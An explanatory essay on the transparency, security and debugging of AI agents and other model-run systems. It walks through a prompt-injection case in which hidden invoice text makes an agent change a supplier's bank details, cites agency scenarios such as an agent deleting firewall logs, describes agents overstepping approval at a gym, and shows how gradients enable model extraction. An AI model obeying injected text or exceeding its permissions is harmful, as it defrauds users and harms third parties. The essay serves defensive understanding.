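# Transparency and understandability of AI systems that run computers

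## What is AI-run computing, and what would it mean to understand it?

In AI-run computing, a trained model decides what a machine does, acts on the machine through tools, or writes the software that the machine runs. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are useful. Nobody writes down the rules it works by, whereas people write conventional software line by line. Someone with enough time can read that software and find out why the computer did what it did. As models come into use in data centres, offices and programming, it becomes a practical question whether people can still find this out, and what they lose if they cannot.

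People wanted to avoid having to understand computers long before these models existed. In 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, launched a programme called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Horn argued that computer systems had grown too complicated for administrators to install, tune and repair by hand, and should manage themselves. IBM's researchers later described the design as a loop in which software monitors a system, analyses the readings, plans a change and carries it out. Administrators would set the goals, and IBM intended to hide the underlying complexity from them, which it considered a feature.

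Matt Welsh, a computer scientist and startup founder, went further in a January 2023 essay called "The End of Programming". He expected trained models to replace most programs and to write the simple ones that remained. In a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) described the change as a break with the field's purpose. Computer science had always aimed at programs that people implement, maintain and understand, and in his view people are bad at all three. He later gave an example in Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, saying that nobody could write down a program that summarises an article, yet language models do it every day. Welsh's forecast has no equivalent of the engineers in IBM's plan, who had written the rules and could read them.

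### Three forms

A data centre runs many jobs on shared machines, and a scheduler decides which job runs where and when. Engineers usually write the scheduler as a set of rules, such as "shortest job first". Decima, a research system that Hongzi Mao and colleagues at MIT presented in 2019, replaced the rules with a neural network. The network receives a description of the waiting jobs, including the order in which the stages of each job must run. It outputs the stage to run next and the number of workers to give that job. The researchers trained it in a simulator with reinforcement learning, which rewarded choices that led to jobs finishing sooner on average. An engineer who wants to know why one job waited an hour has no written rule to read, because the network's choices depend on its learned weights.

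An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Working through a product called Claude Cowork, Claude transcribes photos of the receipts, pulls out amounts and vendors, sorts the expenses into categories and files them in the employer's system, a sequence that no programmer scripted.

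A program written by a model looks most like ordinary software, because it is code. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named the loosest way of producing such code "vibe coding". By his account in Communications of the ACM, he asks for what he wants in plain English, runs the result and pastes any error message back without comment. If that fails, he works around the error or asks for random changes until it goes away. He wrote that the code grows beyond his usual comprehension and that he would have to read through it for a while to understand it.

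In a much stricter case, Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A mathematician can rely on such a proof without having followed it, as long as someone has checked that it states the right theorem. Most software has no such checker, and agents are writing more of it. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects with coding agents at work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

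### The parts of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model supplies the knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Engineers often use the word more broadly, to include all the ordinary software that feeds the model its instructions, keeps its memory and enforces its permissions, and this broader sense is more useful. Tools are the services the model can call, such as email or the expense system. Without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and networks it can reach, so the same agent has different access on a company laptop than on a private phone.

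On each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a text from its standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the tools and the results of every step so far. The model responds with more text, often some reasoning and then a structured request, such as to call the expense system's "submit" function with a particular vendor and amount. The harness, rather than the model, makes the call, after checking the request against the permissions and getting the employee's approval if a rule requires it. If the expense system rejects the hotel charge because it exceeds the nightly cap, the harness adds the rejection to the text and runs the model again. In Anthropic's example, Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, the harness adds the policy to the text, and the model uses it in its next attempt. The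 ordered record of these model calls, tool calls, results and approvals is called a trace.

In such descriptions, "decide" is shorthand for producing the text that specifies the next call. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines do not decide or choose anything and only execute processes. The mechanics are the same whether or not that view is correct.

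The division into parts matters to anyone looking for a fault. An engineer can read the harness, the permissions and usually the tools' code in the ordinary way, but the model is much harder to read. The agent's behaviour still comes from all four parts together, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too much access.

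### What the words mean

Suppose the agent finally gets the hotel bill accepted by splitting it into two claims, each below the cap. This example shows the differences between several terms that people tend to use interchangeably.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. The expense agent is transparent if the employee can find out that it filed two claims, which model it runs on and what permissions it has. NIST adds that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. Transparency gives people a chance to discover these problems, which is hard with an opaque system.

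Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat auditability and legibility as separate principles for agents in their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than a hundred contributors. An agent is auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, during the run and afterwards, which requires tamper-evident logs among other things. It is legible if operators, users and affected outsiders can follow its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. A perfect log of the hotel case would contain both claims, with times, amounts and approvals, but it might not show whether the agent split the bill because company policy treats parking as a separate expense or because two small claims pass where a large one fails. The accounts department needs to know which, because if the agent was avoiding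 the cap, it could do so again next month.

Bengio and colleagues present their findings as exploratory, and their definition of legibility covers only what the system displays. An employee may read a clear account of the agent's plan and still guess wrongly what it will do with the next hotel bill. Understandability is therefore better defined as how well a particular person can use the available information to explain and predict what the system does. Researchers can measure this only by asking people. An account can also be easy to follow but false, if the reasons it gives had no part in causing the behaviour. Researchers say such an account lacks faithfulness.

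NIST draws a different distinction, between explainability and interpretability. Explainability concerns how the system arrived at a decision. Interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the output means to the user, given the system's purpose. In the hotel case, an explanation would identify what in the assembled text, and what computation inside the model, produced a second submission. From an interpretation, the employee would learn that the agent counted parking separately, as the policy permits.

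AI researchers use "interpretability" for the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, which is close to what NIST calls explainability. The same word can therefore mean different things in a policy document and a research paper. NIST is revising its framework, so the wording may change. The 2023 text mostly covers single predictions and recommendations, but with an agent, as Bengio and colleagues observe, there is a whole sequence of planning, tool use and real-world consequences to explain.

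### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs or actions. In 2016 Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose. Most people lack the technical skill to read code. And machine learning is opaque because it calculates with an enormous number of quantities at once, in a way that does not resemble the reasons people give each other.

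Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure, whether to the public or to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, addresses secrecy. It does not help an employee who cannot read what the company discloses; she needs training or an interface that translates it. Neither remedy helps with the scale and form of machine learning. If a company published the billions of numbers that make up a large model's weights, the best engineers in the world could study them and still not be able to explain why one hotel bill became two claims. Explaining that would take research into the model's internals, or a simpler model. If neither is possible, a designer can restrict the model to proposing steps that readable code then checks, or test the system so widely that the tests substitute for understanding.

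The three forms of AI-run computing are opaque in different ways. A company that trains its own scheduler keeps no secrets from its engineers, and they have the technical skill, so the only source of opacity left is the machine learning itself. All three of Burrell's sources make the expense agent opaque to the employee who uses it. None of them explains Karpathy's case well, because he has the whole program in a language he knows, but it is more code than he is going to read.

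Wood and Rebera, building on Burrell, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow it if it were smaller, or when its makers retrain it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone finishes reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when nobody can understand it, for example because the mathematics is unknown or because the system rewrites its own program while it runs. They classify large language models as opaque in both senses, but their reasons don't fully support the claim that these models are opaque in principle. They write that the mathematics may not *yet* be known, and anyone who has a model's weights can inspect every number and every step of the arithmetic. Whether people can use those numbers to explain the model's behaviour is a question for experiments.

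They take the unusual position that soldiers, doctors and others can use an opaque system responsibly if they have sound practical judgment and a minimum knowledge of how the system functions. The argument is philosophical and based mainly on military examples, and they do not specify how much knowledge is enough.

### Who needs to know what

The minimum depends on who is asking. NIST wants information fitted to a person's role and knowledge, and people in different roles need to know almost entirely different things about the expense agent.

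Before an agent acts in her name, the employee needs to know what it is about to do, what it can reach and how to stop it. Afterwards she needs a short list of what it did, and the model's weights are of no use to her. The developer has to reproduce the failure and find the part that caused it, which requires the exact version of the model, the full text it received, the replies from the tools and the code of the harness. The operator, the company that runs the agent (regulators often say "deployer"), is concerned less with any single run than with the pattern over thousands. It needs to know which agents are active, what permissions they have, and whether one has begun to behave oddly while there is still time to halt it. The auditor, who arrives later and has reason not to take anyone's word, must establish which agent acted, for whom, with what authorisation and against which rule, using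 evidence that the people under examination could not have altered.

Some people affected by an AI system never use it. Bengio and colleagues cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives affected people a right to a meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision. No single document can serve everyone, because a developer's trace would be too detailed for an employee, and a summary that suits the employee would give an auditor nothing to check.

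### What "human-centred" means

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who helped found the study of how people use computers, argues that designers wrongly treat automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can override the settings. Shneiderman thinks human-centred AI should likewise aim for high levels of both automation and human control.

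Testing whether people understand such a system requires something an observer can count. One workable measure is whether they can predict, direct, correct and refuse the system. To test prediction, an experimenter can pause the agent before a step, ask the employee what comes next and compare her answer with what the agent does. To test direction, she can tell the agent never to split a bill, and the experimenter can check whether the bills stay whole. To test correction, the experimenter can plant an error and record whether she notices it and can undo it. For refusal, the experimenter can check that the agent stops when she blocks an action or ends the run, and that she can still get her money back by filling in the form herself.

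Anthropic offers controls that correspond to much of this. Users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". In Plan Mode, Claude lays out its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts, and the user can step in at any point after that. The existence of these controls doesn't show that they work, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. Its usage research found that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude stops to check in roughly twice as often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training works. It also means that most of the extra pauses on harder tasks come from the model, and a user who waits for them will miss any mistake the model doesn't flag.

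## Why would security depend on understanding a system?

So far the expense agent has only made mistakes of its own. An attacker tries to cause mistakes, and will prefer a kind that nobody is looking for. The usual argument that defenders must understand a system to protect it from attackers is based on three jobs they do. Before the system goes into use, they review its design for ways to misuse it. While it runs, they watch for behaviour that departs from the design. After a breach, they find the weakness and repair it.

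Reviewing, monitoring and repairing a system all take some understanding of it. A reviewer has to work out everything the design permits, including things its makers never intended. Whoever monitors the system has to know what it would normally do in the circumstances. An engineer who repairs a fault without knowing its cause may block one version of an attack but leave the weakness open to the next. If nobody understands the system well enough to do these jobs, it seems to follow that nobody can secure it.

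The argument could fail if thorough testing can replace review, or if a strong enough barrier around the system makes it unnecessary to know what happens inside.

### Four principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained why testing is not enough to show that a system is secure. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, its makers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. For example, an airline may allow its reservation clerks to book seats but not to print passenger lists. The airline can quickly confirm that a clerk is able to book a seat, but no number of successful bookings will confirm that a clerk has no way of getting the list.

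The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, mentions penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, all of which let users write programs that reached information they had no right to see. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without such flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience, which they described as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four of them bear on whether people need to understand the system.

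Economy of mechanism means keeping a system's design as small and simple as possible. Ordinary users don't try improper routes into a system, so a mistake that opens one can go unnoticed for years. Someone has to find it by inspecting the software line by line, which is only feasible if there are few lines. A large model falls far short of this principle because it has billions of weights and no lines to inspect.

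However, Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about protection mechanisms, the parts of a system that decide who may do what. A payroll program can be complicated if the part that controls access to it is simple. By the same reasoning, a company can use a model that nobody understands, provided the model doesn't decide what is allowed. Suppose the harness refuses any payment above a hundred dollars without a manager's approval. An engineer can check that rule because it takes only a few lines of ordinary code. If the company instead relies on the model's training to make it refuse suspicious payments, the protection mechanism includes a model that nobody can inspect.

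Open design is the principle that a system's protection should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how the protection works. The secret should be a key or password, which is small, easier to guard and replaceable. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. A company that publishes its model's weights technically meets this requirement but gets only part of the benefit. Outsiders can run the model and probe it, but they cannot tell from reading the weights how it will respond to an input that nobody has tried.

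Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine, and should match their own picture of what they are protecting. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they have to translate that picture into a very different specification language. With an agent that takes instructions in plain English, an employee can write "never change a supplier's bank details" without translating it, but nothing enforces the instruction if it only goes into the text that the model reads. She thinks she has set a rule, but it is only one of many influences on the model's output. This mismatch is harder to notice than it was with a clumsy menu of permissions.

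Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since. A harness can meet this part of the requirement by checking each tool call afresh. They also pointed out that complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The harness can identify the agent as the source, but that doesn't show whether the model made the request because of what the employee wrote or something in a document she asked it to read.

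### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. The harness puts this material in the same text as the user's request. Developers can mark where each piece of text came from and train the model to give some sources priority. But the model processes the whole text with the same learned computation, so the markings influence what it does but don't guarantee that it will follow those priorities.

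Suppose a hotel invoice contains a line in tiny white type telling any assistant that reads it to replace the hotel's bank details with a new account number. The employee sees an ordinary invoice, but the software that extracts its text picks up the hidden line, and the model requests a change to the hotel's supplier record. The harness checks whether the employee may edit supplier records. She may, and the agent is working for her, so the change goes through. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken any software, and every permission check has worked as its programmer intended.

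Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It holds authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets it to use that authority on his behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes an imaginary company that gives its procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. Because this happens under the identity of a trusted agent, the agencies write, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company is slow to discover the attack.

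In the hotel case, a typical log entry would give the time, the agent's name, the employee it was acting for, the supplier and the new account number. The entry would be identical if the employee had asked for the change herself. Only the text the model received before the call would differ. An investigator who has that text can find the hidden line, but she then knows only that the line was present, not that it caused the change. To test whether it did, she could run the model with and without the line, but she would need many runs of each because agents can respond differently to the same prompt.

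Automated monitoring also has trouble detecting this attack. Many monitors learn what normal behaviour looks like and raise an alarm at departures from it, but companies do change suppliers' bank details, and this agent had permission to do so. To recognise the change as an attack, a defender has to know what prompted it. Prompt injection therefore gives stronger support to the argument that security depends on understanding a system than a conventional break-in does, because a break-in usually involves some action that the intruder had no permission to take.

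### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

The agencies first advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own identity and the narrowest permissions that its task allows, and a central service should check its authority at every request. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that relies on permissions checked only once, when it started, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. An attacker who controls one of the agent's components can keep using those permissions to reach account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

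While the agent is running, the agencies ask operators to monitor its internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. Operators should record which tools it used and what information it retrieved, keep tool results in a form people can read, and raise an alert when the agent's stated intentions don't match its behaviour. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and should also approve any request to delete logs. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has write access across the file system.

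For repair, they recommend keeping earlier versions that an operator can restore and favouring actions that people can reverse. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter notice that covers some of the same measures, including live monitoring, alerts, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent.

This is expert advice illustrated with invented cases, and the agencies give no figures for how often any of the measures stops an attack. They say that filtering and checking an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and that gaps in existing evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They ask for comprehensive logs but warn that agents' logs are huge, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract anything meaningful. An operator who followed all the advice could still miss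 the line from the hotel invoice among millions of others.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations that, before adopting agents, they should make sure to use only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". This is difficult to reconcile with their other recommendations. Read strictly, it would rule out every large language model, since they warn in the same document that complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee. Perhaps they mean only that the owner should understand the risks. That would fit their conclusion, where they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to limit the damage by putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

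### Checking a rule that stays secret

Some people who want AI systems to be accountable think full disclosure is the wrong thing to ask for. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that when computer systems make official and commercial decisions, such as whom to audit or who gets a visa, disclosing their source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the process is fair. The paper is about fairness, but a security auditor faces much the same problem, because she also has to establish what rule a system followed and may not be able to publish it.

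They argue that disclosure is not enough, partly because even experts often struggle to predict what code will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the decision rule it learned from the data. A person who has read the published rule may also wonder whether anyone applied it to her. If the system picks people at random, an official could rerun it until it picked the person he wanted, and the code would not show this.

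They argued that disclosure is unnecessary because cryptography can establish some facts about a rule without revealing it. Their main tool is the commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose a tax office has a secret rule *P* for choosing which returns to audit. It computes a short string *c* = *C*(*P*, *r*), where *C* is a publicly known function and *r* is a random number that serves as the opening key. If *C* is a good function, nobody can work back from *c* to *P*, and nobody can feasibly find a different rule and key that produce the same *c*. The tax office publishes *c*, for instance in a newspaper, before any returns come in.

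A year later, a taxpayer complains that an official singled her out. The office gives *P* and *r* to a judge in private. The judge computes *C*(*P*, *r*) and compares the result with the string in the old newspaper. If they match, the office fixed its rule before it saw her return and has not changed it since. The judge can then apply *P* to her return and see whether it selects her, without revealing the rule to the public, including any tax cheats. If the rule involves a random draw, the office must also have settled the random numbers in a way that nobody with an interest in the outcome could control.

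A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the judge doesn't need to see the rule either. The statement here would be "I know a rule *P* and a key *r* that produce the published string, and this rule selects this return." In a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll described a protocol that combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs this way to give courts and other overseers evidence that a decision followed the policy, even when the policy stays secret.

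A commitment does not force its maker to be honest. The tax office could refuse to reveal the rule it committed to, or could have published a string that doesn't correspond to any rule. More seriously, these tools show only that the office followed its rule. Kroll and colleagues say that a rule can pass such checks and still be bad policy or even unlawful. Kim (2017) objected in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often originates in society rather than in the code.

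The hotel case shows the corresponding weakness in security. The company that supplies the agent could publish a commitment to its model's weights and later prove that this exact model produced the request to change the bank details. The proof would succeed, because the model did produce that request from a text that included the hidden line. An investigator could use the proof to rule out that anyone had swapped or tampered with the model, but not to learn that the request was an attack.

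Kroll and colleagues therefore refute only the claim that *everyone* must be able to see how a system works. Someone still has to judge whether the rule is good, and they don't suggest that this person should do so without seeing how the system works. They describe testing that relies only on inputs and outputs as the least powerful method available. Testers do better when they can see the code and examine the system in smaller pieces.

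### Containment

A barrier challenges the argument more directly, because it works no matter what is behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that the program can't release the information. The owner of the data doesn't need to know how the program works.

The simplest barrier in their paper is a piece of hardware called a descriptor register. It holds the lowest memory address that a program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. If the register holds 4000 and 1000, the program may use addresses 4000 to 4999. Whenever the program tries to read or write memory, the hardware compares the address with these limits and blocks access to anything outside them. A separate control stops the program from changing the numbers in the register. The hardware makes the same comparison whether the program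 is a chess game, a virus or a neural network.

Engineers can confine an agent in a similar way. If it has no network connection, it can't send a file to an attacker, however well the injection is worded. If the expense system won't let the agent's account edit bank details, the hidden line in the invoice can't get them changed. Software at the boundary can also be verified mathematically, which isn't possible for a large model. Kroll and colleagues point out that researchers have proved that entire operating systems meet their specifications.

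In August 2026, the Australian authorities issued a reminder about their guidance after a small incident that better boundaries might have prevented. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. No attacker was involved, and the agent was doing what its user had asked for, but in a way the user had not approved. A booking system that let customers alter only their own entries would have protected the other customer, even if its programmer knew nothing about the model.

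People can sometimes secure a system without understanding how it works inside, but to contain it they still need to understand its boundary. At the gym, somebody had to know that an agent could reach the waiting list and that customers should not edit one another's entries. A mathematical proof also depends on people, because it shows that the software meets its specification, and a person has to decide whether the specification is right.

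Useful agents also need openings in the barrier. The expense agent needs access to receipts and the payment system, and the attacks that matter will go through those openings. Permissions that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read the payroll file and send email can email the file to a stranger. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. With dozens of tools, no designer will think of every sequence. The designer can either remove permissions until the remaining combinations are few enough to check, which makes the agent less useful, or try to learn more about how the agent tends to behave.

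### When openness helps the attacker

An explanation can also give away the system it explains. Suppose that the company scores each expense claim for risk, using *d* inputs such as the amount, the number of claims that week and the age of the receipt. The simplest such score is linear:

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *b*

Here *x* is the list of inputs for one claim, *w* is the list of weights that set how much each input counts, and *b* is a constant. An attacker who knows *w* and *b* has the entire model and can copy it, or work out which details of a false claim to change to lower its score.

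If the system returns only scores, he can recover the model by submitting claims of his own design. A claim with every input at zero gets the score *b*. A claim with the first input at one and the rest at zero gets *w*₁ + *b*, and subtracting *b* leaves *w*₁. He repeats this for each input and knows every weight and *b* after *d* + 1 queries. Fewer queries would not be enough, because each score gives him one equation and he has *d* + 1 unknowns.

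Suppose the system also explains each score by reporting its gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input. In a linear model that rate is the input's weight, so the explanation of any claim is the complete list of weights, *w*. The attacker can then calculate the constant from the score, since *b* = *f*(*x*) − *w*·*x*. With 200 inputs, he needs 201 queries if he sees only scores, but one query if he also sees the explanation.

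Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that the problem also affects nonlinear models. They proved that an attacker can use gradients to reconstruct a simple neural network, with one hidden layer, in a number of queries that doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has. In their experiments, reconstruction from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstruction from predictions alone. The result applies to systems that reveal exact gradients. A message that a claim scored badly "mainly because the receipt is old" reveals far less, and an employee would probably find it more useful than a list of 200 numbers. One gradient also wouldn't be enough to reconstruct a large language model, because its gradients change from one input to the next.

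Written reasoning raises a similar concern for companies that make language models. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it withheld the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, and showed users a summary instead. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage. A rival could use the full text to train its own model. Withholding the text disadvantages customers, since an operator investigating a strange payment gets only a summary when the full text might have held a clue. Companies also benefit when people accept such reasons for secrecy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that the industry has substantial influence over the arguments about gaming, secrecy and commercial interests that people weigh against transparency.

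Logs expose people as well as companies. The trace that would reveal the line in the hotel invoice also records where the employee slept, what she ate and perhaps what she bought at a pharmacy. It may also hold the passwords and access keys that the agent used, which would make it worth stealing. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call this a paradox. Their article is based on a three-day workshop where thirty experts discussed future risks, so it reports informed opinion rather than experiments. One of their examples is a medical agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Somebody must be able to audit it, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Another example is a security agent that monitors the devices in a home and therefore has to be monitored too.

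### Which secrets are worth keeping

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret. Kerckhoffs's principle is the same idea as Saltzer and Schroeder's open design. They added the practical reason that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

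The principle suggests that hiding the expense score adds little security. Without the explanation, a patient cheat needs 201 queries instead of one, which may take him an extra afternoon. If knowing the weights makes cheating easy, the weakness is that the score relies on details that are easy to fake. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about systems in general, that people game an indicator more readily when it is easy to alter and only loosely related to what it is supposed to measure. The company could check claims against the hotel's own records, which are harder to forge, and audit some claims at random. A cheat who knows how the audits work still can't tell whether his claim will be chosen, so the random draw serves as the key and the rest of the rule can be public.

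Kerckhoffs's principle fits the harness better than the model. An operator can publish the harness's code, keep the passwords secret, and change a password if it leaks. A model that has learned to resist prompt injection has no separate key. Its resistance is spread through the same weights that do everything else, so if an attacker finds a wording that gets past it, the operator has no small part to replace. If the weights are public, the attacker can also try millions of wordings on his own computers without any operator seeing the failed attempts. Publishing a model may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't follow from Kerckhoffs's argument that it is safe.

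The principle also gives no one a reason to publish the employee's receipts, because her personal data are among the things the design is meant to protect, not part of the design itself. For such material, Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving people access according to their role. They list layered audit trails, restricted access to incident records, selective disclosure, and different retention periods for routine data and for evidence. They would judge the scheme by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

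In the hotel case, the employee could see a list of the actions the agent took in her name, while the accounts department could see every change to a supplier's record and the document the agent read just before making it. An investigator could open the full text only after someone reported an incident, and the system would record her access. The judge in the tax example has this kind of access, since he can read a rule that the public can't. The workshop did not test these proposals. They also leave a full record in someone's charge, and an attacker who wants the employee's data or the company's access keys will target that person's account first.

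## How does opacity get in the way of debugging?

An investigator who has the full record of an agent's run still has to work out what went wrong. With ordinary software, programmers reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the cause and confirm that the fault has gone. Suppose an expense program rejects every receipt dated 29 February. A programmer enters such a receipt and sees it rejected. She follows the code to a line that gives February 28 days, corrects it and enters the receipt again. The program accepts it, and she only needs to try once because the program will treat the same receipt the same way tomorrow.

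Now suppose the expense agent splits hotel bills into two claims in about one run in twenty, and the company wants it to stop. All four steps become harder.

### Reproducing the fault

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same receipts can therefore lead to two claims on Monday and one on Tuesday. A developer can make the software always pick the most likely token. Even then, the output of a model on a provider's servers may vary, because the servers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

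The developer has to repeat the run until the fault appears. If it occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05, she wants

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

She needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once. After 14 runs her chance is about even.

Each repetition should also start from the same state, and it is easy to leave part of that state out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then resumed five copies of each. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random-number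 sequence that decided which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

A developer who compared the copies only with each other would have thought her replay was exact. She would also have missed the problem if she had checked only whether the task succeeded, because that result never changed. The experiment used a fixed script instead of the model, so it doesn't measure how far real agents drift.

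A developer can reconstruct only what somebody saved, so a team has to decide what to save before anything goes wrong. If it starts keeping traces after the first strange hotel claim, it will have no trace of that claim. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when things don't go as expected. Another said that businesses need transparency before they can trust such a system in the long run, but early on they mostly want proof that it works, which is the catch-22 of the title. Many of the others wanted openness from the start. One wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because that was where errors could arise. Interviews with 13 people at one company can't show how common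 either attitude is.

### From features to traces

After the developer reproduces the split bill, she has no faulty line of code to look for. The harness may be correct, and nobody wrote a part of the model to handle hotel bills.

Before agents became common, researchers tried to find faults in models by using feature attributions, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is a map of the pixels that mattered most. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could have depended very little on what the networks had learned.

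Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues planted bugs in image classifiers and checked whether attribution maps exposed them. The maps revealed a model that relied on the background of a picture instead of the animal in it. But they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples, and maps from several methods did not distinguish a properly trained model from one whose upper layers the researchers had reset. People who used the maps to look for defective models failed to identify them and relied mostly on the models' predictions.

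The results were even less encouraging in a 2022 follow-up, which assumed that the user did not know which misleading cue to look for, as is usual in debugging. The methods it tested were ineffective, especially for cues such as a slight blur, and attributions sometimes pointed to a misleading cue in models that did not use it. Other researchers have exposed a model's reliance on misleading cues by extracting a readable decision tree from it.

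An attribution explains a single output, but the split bill resulted from a long sequence of outputs. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared attributions with the study of traces. They first trained a simple classifier to pick out IT jobs from job advertisements. When they altered the text slightly, the ranking of the most important words stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order).

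They then took traces of an agent attempting 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another model, GPT-5, checked each trace for six kinds of fault without knowing whether the task had succeeded. The fault most closely associated with failure was losing track of the state of the task, which GPT-5 found in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs succeeded 73.5% of the time without this fault and 37.5% of the time with it. Feature attribution applied to these lists of faults gave a sensible ranking of which faults matter in general, but did not identify what had gone wrong in a particular run.

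The evidence favors traces for debugging agents, but only weakly, because nobody measured whether developers with a trace repaired anything faster. GPT-5 also flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a mistake that stands out in a trace may not be why the run failed. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's table of results lists 28 and 22.

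### Finding the responsible step

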